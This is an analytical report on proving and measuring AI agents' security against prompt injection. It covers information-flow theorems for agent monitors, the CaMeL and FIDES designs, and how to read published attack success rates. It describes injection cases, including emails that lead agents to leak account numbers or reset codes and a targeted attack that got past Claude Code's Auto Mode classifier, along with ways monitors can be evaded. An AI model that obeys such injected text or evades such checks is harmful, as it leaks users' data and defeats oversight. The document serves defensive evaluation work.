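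The classical property for protecting private data is noninterference. Let s be the user's private data, a the text that the attacker sends to the agent, and Obs(s, a) everything the attacker then receives. Noninterference requires that:

*For every a, and for any two values s₁ and s₂ of the private data, Obs(s₁, a) = Obs(s₂, a).*

Noninterference requires that an attacker receive the same messages whatever the private data are, so that the attacker learns nothing about the data. But many useful agents disclose data on purpose. Suppose Alice's assistant answers emailed meeting requests with the times when she is free. Anyone can send a request, including an attacker, and the reply depends on her calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference by answering. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) reject noninterference for a similar reason in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.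 They write that enforcing it would essentially mean banning every call with publicly visible effects once the agent may have read something secret.

The usual remedy is declassification, which adds a list of facts that the agent may release. Someone has to write that list for each task, and users give agents tasks in ordinary sentences. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing code, and then to summarize the same issue. The right permissions change between the two requests, and by the second one the agent has read text that strangers wrote.

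### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

PlanTERS avoids the list by comparing the agent with a reference agent. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is also a leak of the reference agent:

*If some a gives Obs_agent(s₁, a) ≠ Obs_agent(s₂, a), then some a′ gives Obs_ref(s₁, a′) ≠ Obs_ref(s₂, a′).*

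In other words, if an attacker can use an injection to tell two possible values of the private data apart, they could also have done so by sending an input the task was meant to handle. The inputs a and a′ may differ. The idea comes from work on processor attacks such as Spectre, where researchers compare a processor that runs instructions ahead of time with one that runs them in order.

Dongol tries the definition on small agents. In one example, Alice asks for a summary of an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her the summary. The attacker wrote the email, which contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it. If the model obeys, the attacker's server receives the number. The reference agent sends the attacker nothing because the plan doesn't include a fetch. The real agent is insecure because it can send the number when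 the reference agent can't. In the "fenced summariser", one added rule makes the monitor withdraw the fetch tool when the agent reads the email. The model can still request the address, but the monitor denies the call, so the agent is relatively secure.

In the "meeting reply" case, the attacker sends Alice's calendar assistant an email that isn't a meeting request but tells it to send her calendar, and the model obeys. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar by asking for a meeting. Alice never authorised that disclosure, but the property concerns only what the attacker can learn.

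The same assistant becomes insecure if it can also read a private reset code left over from another task. The attacker's email tells the model to include the code, and the model does. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so this agent leaks. It handles calendars exactly as before, and only its access to data has changed. An approver therefore can't reuse an earlier verdict when an agent gains a permission. Adding a tool can have the same effect. The unfenced summariser is secure with only the inbox or only the fetch tool, but leaks with both.

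Two further cases concern human approval. In the first, Alice's approval of a reply permits the next call to the send tool, whatever it contains. If the model obeys an injected instruction after she approves but before the plan sends her reply, the injected call can use her approval to send out her private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply she wanted. In the second, Alice approves the exact arguments of the call, so an injected call gets through only if it sends precisely the reply she approved. This still leaves a small leak to an attacker who can time messages, because the injected call sends the reply one step early if the private data happen to equal it. For the invoice firm, a confirmation screen must therefore tie approval to a particular payee, account and amount, since approval of "the next payment" would let an injected payment go first.

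The definition also has a weakness that matters for passwords and PINs. Suppose the plan is to read one guess from the attacker and reply whether it equals a secret number, but an injection makes the agent send the number itself. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two values of the secret, some guess would have told them apart. Yet the reference agent reveals only one yes or no per run. A stricter version, uniform relative security, rules this out by requiring the reference agent's input to depend only on the attacker's input, not on the secret.

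### The fence theorem

The verdict on the fenced summariser covers one attack, while the fence theorem covers every plan. A fence is a monitor rule that withdraws a set of tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. An agent with a fence is relatively secure, in the uniform sense too, if:

- the fence withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call
- nothing later gives those tools back
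- each instruction that the model obeys produces a single tool call
- the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, which does not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers
- the attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing
- the run ends or, if it may go on forever, the model does not keep obeying injections forever

The proof compares the monitored agent with a reference agent. An injected call can come only after the first untrusted read, so the monitor denies it and the attacker sees nothing. The reference agent waits during that step, and at every other step the two agents do the same thing.

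A proof's result may not hold if one of its conditions is dropped. If an injection can run a small program instead of making one call, the program can overwrite a variable that the plan later sends, replacing its contents with a secret. The secret then leaves in the plan's own message, which the fence permits. If the agent processes emails in a loop and gets its send tool back for each one, an instruction from an earlier email may still be in the model's context and take effect when the tool returns. The loop is safe if the tool returns only in a new session with an empty context.

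The guarantee also depends on what the attacker can see. The basic definition compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages between reads. Suppose a monitor lets an agent fetch only one permitted page, and an injection makes the agent fetch that page if a secret is 0 and try to fetch a forbidden page otherwise. An attacker who can see whether the permitted fetch happens learns whether the secret is 0. The basic definition misses this leak, but a version that also tracks when each step happens detects it.

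A fence can also stop useful work. Dongol models a reported attack in which a stranger's message on GitHub, a site for sharing code, got an agent to publish private data in a proposed code change. Withdrawing the tool for proposing changes blocks the attack, but the user had asked the agent to look at such messages, and it may need that tool to deal with them. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the tool too, so even a monitor that denied every call would pass. The invoice agent could not work with a fence around its payment tool, since it has to read an invoice before paying it.

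### What PlanTERS assumes and leaves out

The definitions and proofs behind the verdicts on 25 agents fill about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL. Dongol generated the theorems and proofs with help from Claude Code. This does not weaken the proofs, because Isabelle checked every one. But a person has to judge whether the definitions describe real agents, because Isabelle cannot check that.

Many of the "secure" verdicts are also narrow, because a verdict covers only the attack in its example unless the table of results gives a wider scope. The verdict on spotlighting is also conditional. This defence marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it. The agent is secure if the model follows that request and leaks if it doesn't, and no proof can establish which a real model will do.

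To apply the theorems to a deployed agent, the deployer must establish seven assumptions:

1. Trusted execution: an interpreter runs the plan, so the model cannot skip or change its steps.
2. Complete mediation: no tool call or read of untrusted content bypasses the monitor, and the monitor handles requests one after another.
3. Mediated reads: untrusted content enters the model's context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
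4. Silent denials: a refused request has no effect that the attacker can see.
5. Limited observation: the attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps. Showing the user a reply must not load an image from the attacker's server, for example.
6. Fresh sessions: a new session clears everything that the model kept from untrusted content.
7. Trusted channels: the attacker cannot write to a source that the agent trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders doesn't qualify.

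PlanTERS leaves out multi-agent systems, side channels, mistakes by the planner, and tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. It also excludes hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent act without leaking anything. Hijacking is the main risk for the invoice firm. An agent can pay £900 to an attacker without revealing any private data, so relative security does not rule this out.

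The PlanTERS theorem also doesn't cover ordinary agents, whose model chooses each call as it goes, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. If the invoice agent works this way, PlanTERS gives the firm useful design rules, but the theorem doesn't apply. The firm's evidence about payments is still the Cedar policy and the monitor that enforces it.

### How CaMeL and FIDES obtain their guarantees

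CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, from Microsoft, are two agent designs from 2025 that use rules to control where data can go. Both build on the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023 to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
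2. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter attaches a tag to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in an invoice could not add a payment to the plan, but it could make the quarantined model report the wrong amount, which the policy would then have to catch.

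The case for CaMeL's security is an argument from its design, which enforces policies with ordinary code. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, note that CaMeL has no theorem showing that its data tracking is sound, and they found two leaks. In the first, a program sets a variable called `rich` to false unless the customer's balance is above a threshold. If the balance is high, the program skips that assignment, so CaMeL never tags `rich` as secret. The value still reveals that the balance is high, but an email sent only when `rich` is true passes the check. The second leak arises because CaMeL retries failed plans in a loop outside the tracked code. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

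CaMeL's privileged model writes plans from the user's request, so an attacker who controls only the untrusted data can exploit these leaks only if that request produces code with the right structure. This makes the leaks harder to exploit than a missing check, but they still rule out a general claim that secret data cannot escape. Dongol found a related leak in a model of CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to prevent that leak, but PlanTERS does not yet cover strict mode.

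FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything derived from several sources gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables so that they don't affect the planning model. A deployer can set rules for each argument of a tool call, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message. For the invoice agent, similar rules could require the payee to come from the firm's records and let the amount come from the invoice.

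Costa and colleagues prove that a mathematical model of the agent satisfies a property called explicit secrecy. This property rules out direct flows, such as copying a secret into a public message, but permits indirect ones, in which an attacker infers something from the tools the agent called. It also doesn't account for timing. The name of a property can mislead even specialists. Garby and colleagues call this FIDES result a noninterference theorem, although Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because they considered noninterference too restrictive.

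In tests on AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent using GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 succeeded, because the planning model could then open a variable that held untrusted text and continue acting. A stricter planner that could not open its variables stopped every attack even without policies, but it completed fewer tasks. The FIDES result also depends on how the data was labelled. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A firm deploying an agent has no such list, and a field that it wrongly labels as trusted is open to attack. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) state in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the guarantee requires appropriate labels and correct policies. Designs like these also rely on the user, the planning model and the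 tools being trustworthy.

### What the guarantees cost

Aljumaily and colleagues cite figures in which CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) likewise describes CaMeL's performance as comparable. Later runs are much less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released code to run on all of AgentDojo and found that no attack succeeded in 629 cases, but CaMeL solved only 29 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. In the banking tests by Garby and colleagues, turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed. Differences in models and adaptations may explain part of the gap. A buyer should still ask whether a vendor measured task completion while running the same checks that its security claim depends on.

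FIDES also completed fewer tasks than an agent without security policies. With GPT-4o and its policies on, it completed 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for a basic agent without any. Many of the failures were intended, because some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent. The invoice firm will probably face the same conflict wherever staff want the agent to act on what a supplier has written.

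Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unfair to systems with strict rules. The undefended agent may take any action, while an agent whose call is blocked fails the task. In a real deployment, the system could ask a person to approve the blocked call. Commercial agents already ask for approval often, and label-based rules can show which requests are unnecessary. On AgentDojo, a basic version of such rules cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5, and the agent completed no fewer tasks. This benefits a firm that would otherwise have staff confirm every payment.

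### From the model to the running code

The theorems behind PlanTERS and FIDES are about mathematical models. Programmers write the deployed software separately, so a mistake in it can break the guarantee even if the proof is correct. Garby and colleagues narrowed this gap with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They used the proof assistant Lean to prove theorems about the interpreter itself, the program that calls the language model and runs the agent. The theorems cover every program in the language, including agents that write and run code.

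LLMbda provides a form of noninterference with two relaxations. An attacker may still learn something from whether a run finishes, and a program may use an explicit instruction to treat untrusted data as trusted. A reviewer can search the code for every use of that instruction. In AgentDojo's banking tests, attacks on an agent built this way succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. These successes don't necessarily contradict the theorem, because the benchmark checks whether the attacker reached a goal, while the theorem concerns the flow of labelled data. An approver should ask which permitted flow or assumption allowed each attack to succeed.

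A proof can also concern a single plan. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with a checker that examines each plan before any tool runs. For instance, it can prove that every path through the plan closes an incident ticket, whereas a monitor cannot force the agent to close one. The checker works on a simplified version of the plan and sometimes rejects a safe plan because of how it simplifies loops.

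| Design | What the proof rules out | Artefact |
|---|---|---|
| PlanTERS | Leaks through injection that the task itself could not cause | Mathematical model of an agent and its monitor |
| FIDES | Direct flows of secret data to places the attacker can see | Mathematical model of the agent loop |
| CaMeL | No theorem yet | Running code with policy checks |
| LLMbda | Influence of secret data on public results, except through whether a run finishes | The interpreter that runs the agent |
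| CaMeLoT | Paths through a plan that break a stated rule | Simplified model of one plan |

### Where verified systems have failed

Agents with proofs are too new to have much of a track record, but other verified software has one. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems that had machine-checked proofs and kept data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs, none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools, and two in the specifications.

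In one system, a client could hide a second command inside an ordinary request and the server would run it, which is similar to prompt injection. Another system's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, so a duplicated network packet could make the server repeat an operation without violating the theorem. If the request were a payment, the customer might pay twice. One fault in a verification tool could make it accept incorrect programs.

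Three research prototypes are a small sample, but studies of other software show the same pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that most of the bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, were in the final stage, which prints the machine instructions and is outside the proof. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found specification errors that had gone unnoticed for years. In one case, the verifiers had replaced a function with a simplified stand-in, and a mistake in the stand-in hid another error.

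Some specifications also hold for trivial reasons. In an example from PlanTERS that Dongol points out, an agent that runs in an endless loop is automatically secure under the definition for finished runs, because it never finishes. The meaningful result for that agent uses the definition for runs that may never end.

### Testing the assumptions one by one

A proof moves the risk of failures like these to a much smaller area. In the study by Fonseca and colleagues, the components at fault typically had a few hundred lines of code, and a toolkit that tested only the unverified parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs. CompCert has had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. A proof also makes testing more productive because testers can see where a fault could still matter, and can inspect and test each written assumption separately.

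The invoice firm could do much of this testing without reading any mathematics. To test complete mediation, it can list every password and access key on the agent's machine and try to pay someone without using the monitor. To test limited observation, it can put an image link to its own server in a test invoice and check whether the server receives a visit. To test fresh sessions, it can plant a harmless instruction in one session and look for its effects in the next. That last test would probably have exposed the attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory. In the PlanTERS model of that attack, the fresh-sessions assumption is the one that fails, and treating the stored memory as untrusted restores the guarantee.

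A firm can't confirm some assumptions by experiment, for example that a planner will understand every future request. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on a component that behaves probabilistically. If a guarantee depends on a language model making the right decision, the firm needs to measure how often the model gets it wrong, and the guarantee is only as strong as that measurement. Even a correct guarantee doesn't prevent harm from actions the rules allow.

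### Questions for a vendor who claims proof

1. What is the exact statement of the theorem? Would a payment to an attacker's account violate it, or only a leak of data?
2. What may the attacker control besides the text that the agent reads? Does that include tool descriptions, stored memory or other agents?
3. Can the attacker see refused requests, timing, or which web pages the agent opens?
4. Does the theorem cover every behaviour of the language model, or only the attacks in your examples?
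5. Does it cover an agent whose model chooses each call as it goes, and does your product work that way?
6. Is the proof about a mathematical model or about the software we would run? Who checks it again after an update?
7. What must we trust for the guarantee to hold, and is a language model on that list?
8. How did you test each assumption, and may we repeat the tests in our own systems?
9. Who labels the data and writes the policies, and how does the system treat data that nobody has labelled?
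10. With every check switched on, what share of tasks like ours does the agent complete, and how often does it ask a person for approval?

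## Reading an attack success rate

A vendor without a proof usually quotes an attack success rate. Suppose the invoice firm is considering an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer of 2026. Between July and November, three organisations published five rates for that model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) covers direct attacks, in which a user tries to override instructions that should take priority. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figure for indirect attacks, which arrive in material the agent reads. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two more rates, from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The fifth is in *FrontierBreach*, for which the security company PromptArmor attacked agents during long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

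| Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol | Tester | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks written by an automated attacker | OpenAI | 0.05% |
| Indirect attacks | OpenAI | 3.77% |
| Indirect attacks on the coding agent Codex, with automatic review of its actions | Trajectory Labs | 5.83% |
| The same attacks on Codex with full access | Trajectory Labs | 19.03% |
| Indirect attacks during office tasks | PromptArmor | 33.3% |

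The highest of the five rates is more than 600 times the lowest, but all five can be correct. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in production. The same is true of the other three rates.

### Six questions about a reported rate

1. What were the attacks, and who wrote them? The invoice firm's attackers write invoices and emails, so OpenAI's indirect rate matters to the firm far more than the direct rate, which is about 75 times lower. The tester's interests matter too. A developer benefits from a low rate on its own model, and a company that sells protection benefits from a high one. PromptArmor advertises that its benchmark has the highest success rates against leading models.

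2. How many attempts did the attacker get, and what is the rate a share of? Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its safety tests.) If 0.41% of attempts succeed, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 200 has a 56% chance of getting through. If only 0.41% of scenarios fell within 200 attempts, the model is much safer.

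3. Which safeguards were on? *Prompt Injection Robustness* lists Anthropic's results for browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. The attacks succeeded 80.41% of the time without safeguards and 7.43% with them. A model's name doesn't settle this question, because developers sell the same model in different forms. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards, as Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

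4. Which tools did the agent have, and in which product? *Shattering the 99% Security Illusion* describes an experiment called Ghostcommit, in which researchers ran one Claude Sonnet model in several coding products and gave it an image containing malicious instructions. In Claude Code, the agent refused ten times out of ten. In Cursor and Antigravity, it obeyed ten times out of ten.

5. What counted as success, and who judged it? Some tests use a language model as the judge, and the same article reports that changing the judge can shift leaderboard results by as much as 14 percentage points. AgentDojo's coded checks avoid this problem.

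6. Did the developer train the model on similar attacks? OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5.2 system card, according to the article, that two of its injection tests came from the same data as the training examples. A good score on those tests could not show how the model would handle new attacks.

The firm should also ask how much reasoning the model did before acting, because the effect on the attack success rate is hard to predict. With extended thinking on, Opus 4.6's rate rose from 14.8% to 21.7% on one benchmark but fell from 20.0% to 17.8% on tasks where it controlled a computer through the screen.

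### What a clean test can show

Some vendors report that no attack succeeded. The best-known recent case is the test behind two of the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. It mainly evaluated Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature that replaces most requests for human approval. In Auto Mode, a classifier (a trained model that sorts inputs into categories) reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. This is what Baracaldo calls soft enforcement.

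Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic did not see and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm to a real user, such as stolen data, financial fraud or phishing for passwords. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode.

A clean result still leaves room for a success rate above zero. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If n attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

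*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.*

For 720 attempts the bound is about 0.42%, or one success in 240.

But the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. If the trick in a scenario fails once, it will probably fail on the other nine runs too. In the extreme case, ten runs of a scenario provide no more information than one, so n is 72 and the bound rises to about 4.1%, or one success in 25.

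The appropriate bound probably lies between these values and depends on the correlation ρ between runs of the same scenario. A common approximation for the effective number of trials here is 720/(1 + 9ρ). If ρ is 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent runs, and the bound is about 2.3%. A test with no successes can't be used to estimate ρ, because every run had the same result. The Codex results might help, because a rate of 5.83% means 42 successes in 720 attempts, and ρ would be higher if those were concentrated in five scenarios than if they were spread over 42. An approver should ask for results by scenario as well as the overall rate.

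The test also provides little evidence about Auto Mode itself. When Trajectory Labs ran the latest Claude models in a mode that skips permission checks, the average attack success rate was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent. The test provides more evidence about OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which reduced the attack success rate on Codex from 19.03% to 5.83%.

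Even the wider bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. They were new to every model in the results, but they were static attacks for Auto Mode because nobody revised them against it. It is unclear whether optimising against Opus 4.7 favoured Claude or Codex. Attacks developed on one Claude model may carry over more easily to another, but Anthropic may have fixed the weaknesses of Opus 4.7 in its successors.

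Less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported that a targeted attack succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three of five runs, three of five and four of five. For three successes in five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. The sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely, but even the bottom of that interval is more than three times the 4.1% bound.

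The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs estimated how often attacks from its own collection would work, while wunderwuzzi looked for one attack that would work, as a real attacker does. Anthropic says Auto Mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### When an attacker can try again

An attacker who can send one invoice can usually send a hundred. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

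*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation is a useful warning, but real attempts are not independent, so the true chance can be much higher or lower.

Putting the average success rate into the formula overstates the risk from repeated attempts when the chance of success varies between scenarios but stays fixed within each one. This is because each extra attempt adds less in a scenario where the attack is already likely to succeed. For example, if an attack always works in one of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 99, the average rate is 1%, and after 100 attempts at each scenario the attacker has still succeeded in only 1% of them.

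Anthropic's February 2026 results for Opus 4.6 show this effect. VentureBeat reports that, when the model controlled a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have been 86% after ten attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so every attempt failed in more than a fifth of cases. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

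The formula understates the risk when the attacker learns. Someone who sees how the agent responded to the first invoice can write a better second one, so the chance of success rises with each attempt. The attacker may also be able to practise on a copy of the same agent, so even the first suspicious invoice a firm sees may already have been refined.

Defenders can make repeated attempts harder. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. The invoice firm could suspend payments to a supplier after two refused calls involving that supplier's invoices. A test that restarts the agent after every attempt leaves out the effect of such a rule, so its figure for 200 attempts may overstate the attack success rate against a system that counts blocked actions.

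An approver should therefore ask for success rates measured after one, ten and a hundred attempts, instead of calculating them from a single rate. The attackers in those tests should have been able to see what happened to their earlier attempts.

### Failures too rare to measure

Suppose the firm wants evidence that fewer than one injected invoice in 100,000 leads to a wrong payment. Using the same 95% bound, it would need about 300,000 independent trials without a successful attack. If one attack succeeded, the firm would need about 474,000 trials in all.

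Finding representative attacks is a bigger obstacle than computing time. A tester could run the 72 Trajectory Labs scenarios more than 4,000 times each to reach 300,000 runs, but if the repeats added no information, the bound would still be 4.1%. The firm would need 300,000 different attacks that represent what real attackers will do, and nobody knows how to draw such a sample.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the general problem for software whose failure could kill people, such as the flight controls of an airliner. A typical requirement for such software is less than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so no one can demonstrate that reliability by running the software and waiting.

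They also showed how little a clean record proves by itself. If software has run for a certain time without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about one half. The same reasoning works for attacks. Suppose that before the test every value of p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next n are also clean is:

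*(n + 1)/(2n + 1)*

For 720 trials this is almost exactly 50%. An approver who has other reasons to trust the system can justify a higher figure, but that figure then depends partly on those reasons, so they need checking too. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence raises the reliability one can demonstrate, but not enough to meet the most extreme requirements.

Their problem was in some ways easier than the firm's. Statistical testing assumes that the tests resemble the conditions of use. That assumption is safer for aircraft software, which has to handle conditions such as weather, than for an AI agent, whose attackers search for weaknesses. Aircraft software also changes more slowly than AI models. OpenAI published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol in July and August 2026, and by October it was reporting on a successor, GPT-6 Sol. Each new model needs new tests,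 because clean trials on the old model are only indirect evidence about the new one.

OpenAI makes a similar point about its alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A correction in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Rates can still support weaker claims. About 300 independent trials with no successful attack can put p below 1%, and about 3,000 can put it below 0.1%. The firm may be able to accept such a bound if the largest permitted payment is £999, but if one wrong call could empty the account, it can't rely on any rate a tester could realistically measure.

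### The Attacker Moves Second

Machine learning has a long history of defences that passed their tests and then failed against targeted attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough demonstration for language models. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Some defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model produce forbidden content.

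The researchers did not invent a new kind of attack. They used a loop that proposes candidate attacks, scores the results, selects the most promising ones and updates the next round of proposals. They had four ways to run it:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks and rewards it for the ones that come closest to working.
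- Search methods keep a population of attacks and have a language model vary the best ones.
- Human red-teamers rely on their own judgement. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

For each of the 12 defences, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. The success rate exceeded 90% against most of the defences.

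Two of the defences, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, are simple enough for the invoice firm to have considered. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo's static attacks, the researchers measured success rates as low as 1%. Their search method raised the rate above 95% for both defences. Competition participants found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help against such an attack, because the agent already treats the malicious task as part of that request.

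Retellings of these results show how easily a rate can be misreported. *Shattering the 99% Security Illusion* reports that the researchers breached over 90% of the defences and that human attackers had a success rate of 100%. In the original paper, 90% is the share of attacks that succeeded against most of the defences, and 100% is the share of scenarios in which human attackers succeeded, not the share of their attempts.

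A deployer could object that Nasr and colleagues gave themselves unrealistic resources. They say they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much it would cost to break, and few criminals will pay for days of computing time to steal £900. The researchers reply that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. This reply is strongest for widely used products, where an attacker can pay to develop an attack once and reuse it on thousands of customers. Cost probably does give some protection to a small firm with an unusual setup, but an approver would need a test with a stated budget to know how much.

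The study's attack success rates are now out of date because they describe defences published by 2025. The researchers also warned at the time that the rates for different defences were not comparable. But the study changed what counts as a convincing test, and developers have since begun building their own adaptive attackers.

### GPT-Red and the rates in late 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model it trained to attack other models and keeps for internal use. During training, GPT-Red earned a reward whenever it caused a valid failure, such as a successful injection, while defending models earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind.

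OpenAI tested whether GPT-Red's skill carried over to new situations by copying the scenarios of an earlier red-teaming study and having both people and GPT-Red attack an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the human red-teamers did so in 13%. As recently as 2025, Nasr and colleagues had described skilled people as better than automated attacks. An approver can no longer assume that a human red team is the hardest test available.

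OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI measured this in environments it had kept out of training, so the model had not simply memorised the cases. But the model had learned to resist this particular attacker's methods, so the figure is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red and much weaker evidence that it would work against other attackers.

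Training against a known type of attack does not always eliminate it. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports only that the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10%.

The next model, GPT-6 Sol, did somewhat better on both kinds of attack. OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that it resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. About one indirect attack in 35 therefore succeeded. In the June 2026 system card covering Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

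PromptArmor's benchmark compares newer models from several developers on one set of attacks. The company took tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic office work, and inserted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. These are some of the results:

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
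| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

Opus 5 has an attack success rate of 10% here, although no attack on it succeeded in Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts in Auto Mode. The two tests used different attacks, tasks and safeguards.

The intervals are about as wide as 200 independent trials would give, which is too few to rank models that score close together. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 differ by 2.4 points, with a margin of error of about 5.7 if the results are independent, so the benchmark does not show which is safer. Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 differ by 7.6 points, with a margin of about 4.7 under the same assumption, so Gemini is probably more resistant to these particular attacks. If PromptArmor ran each case several times, the true margins could be wider, for the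 same reason as in the Auto Mode test.

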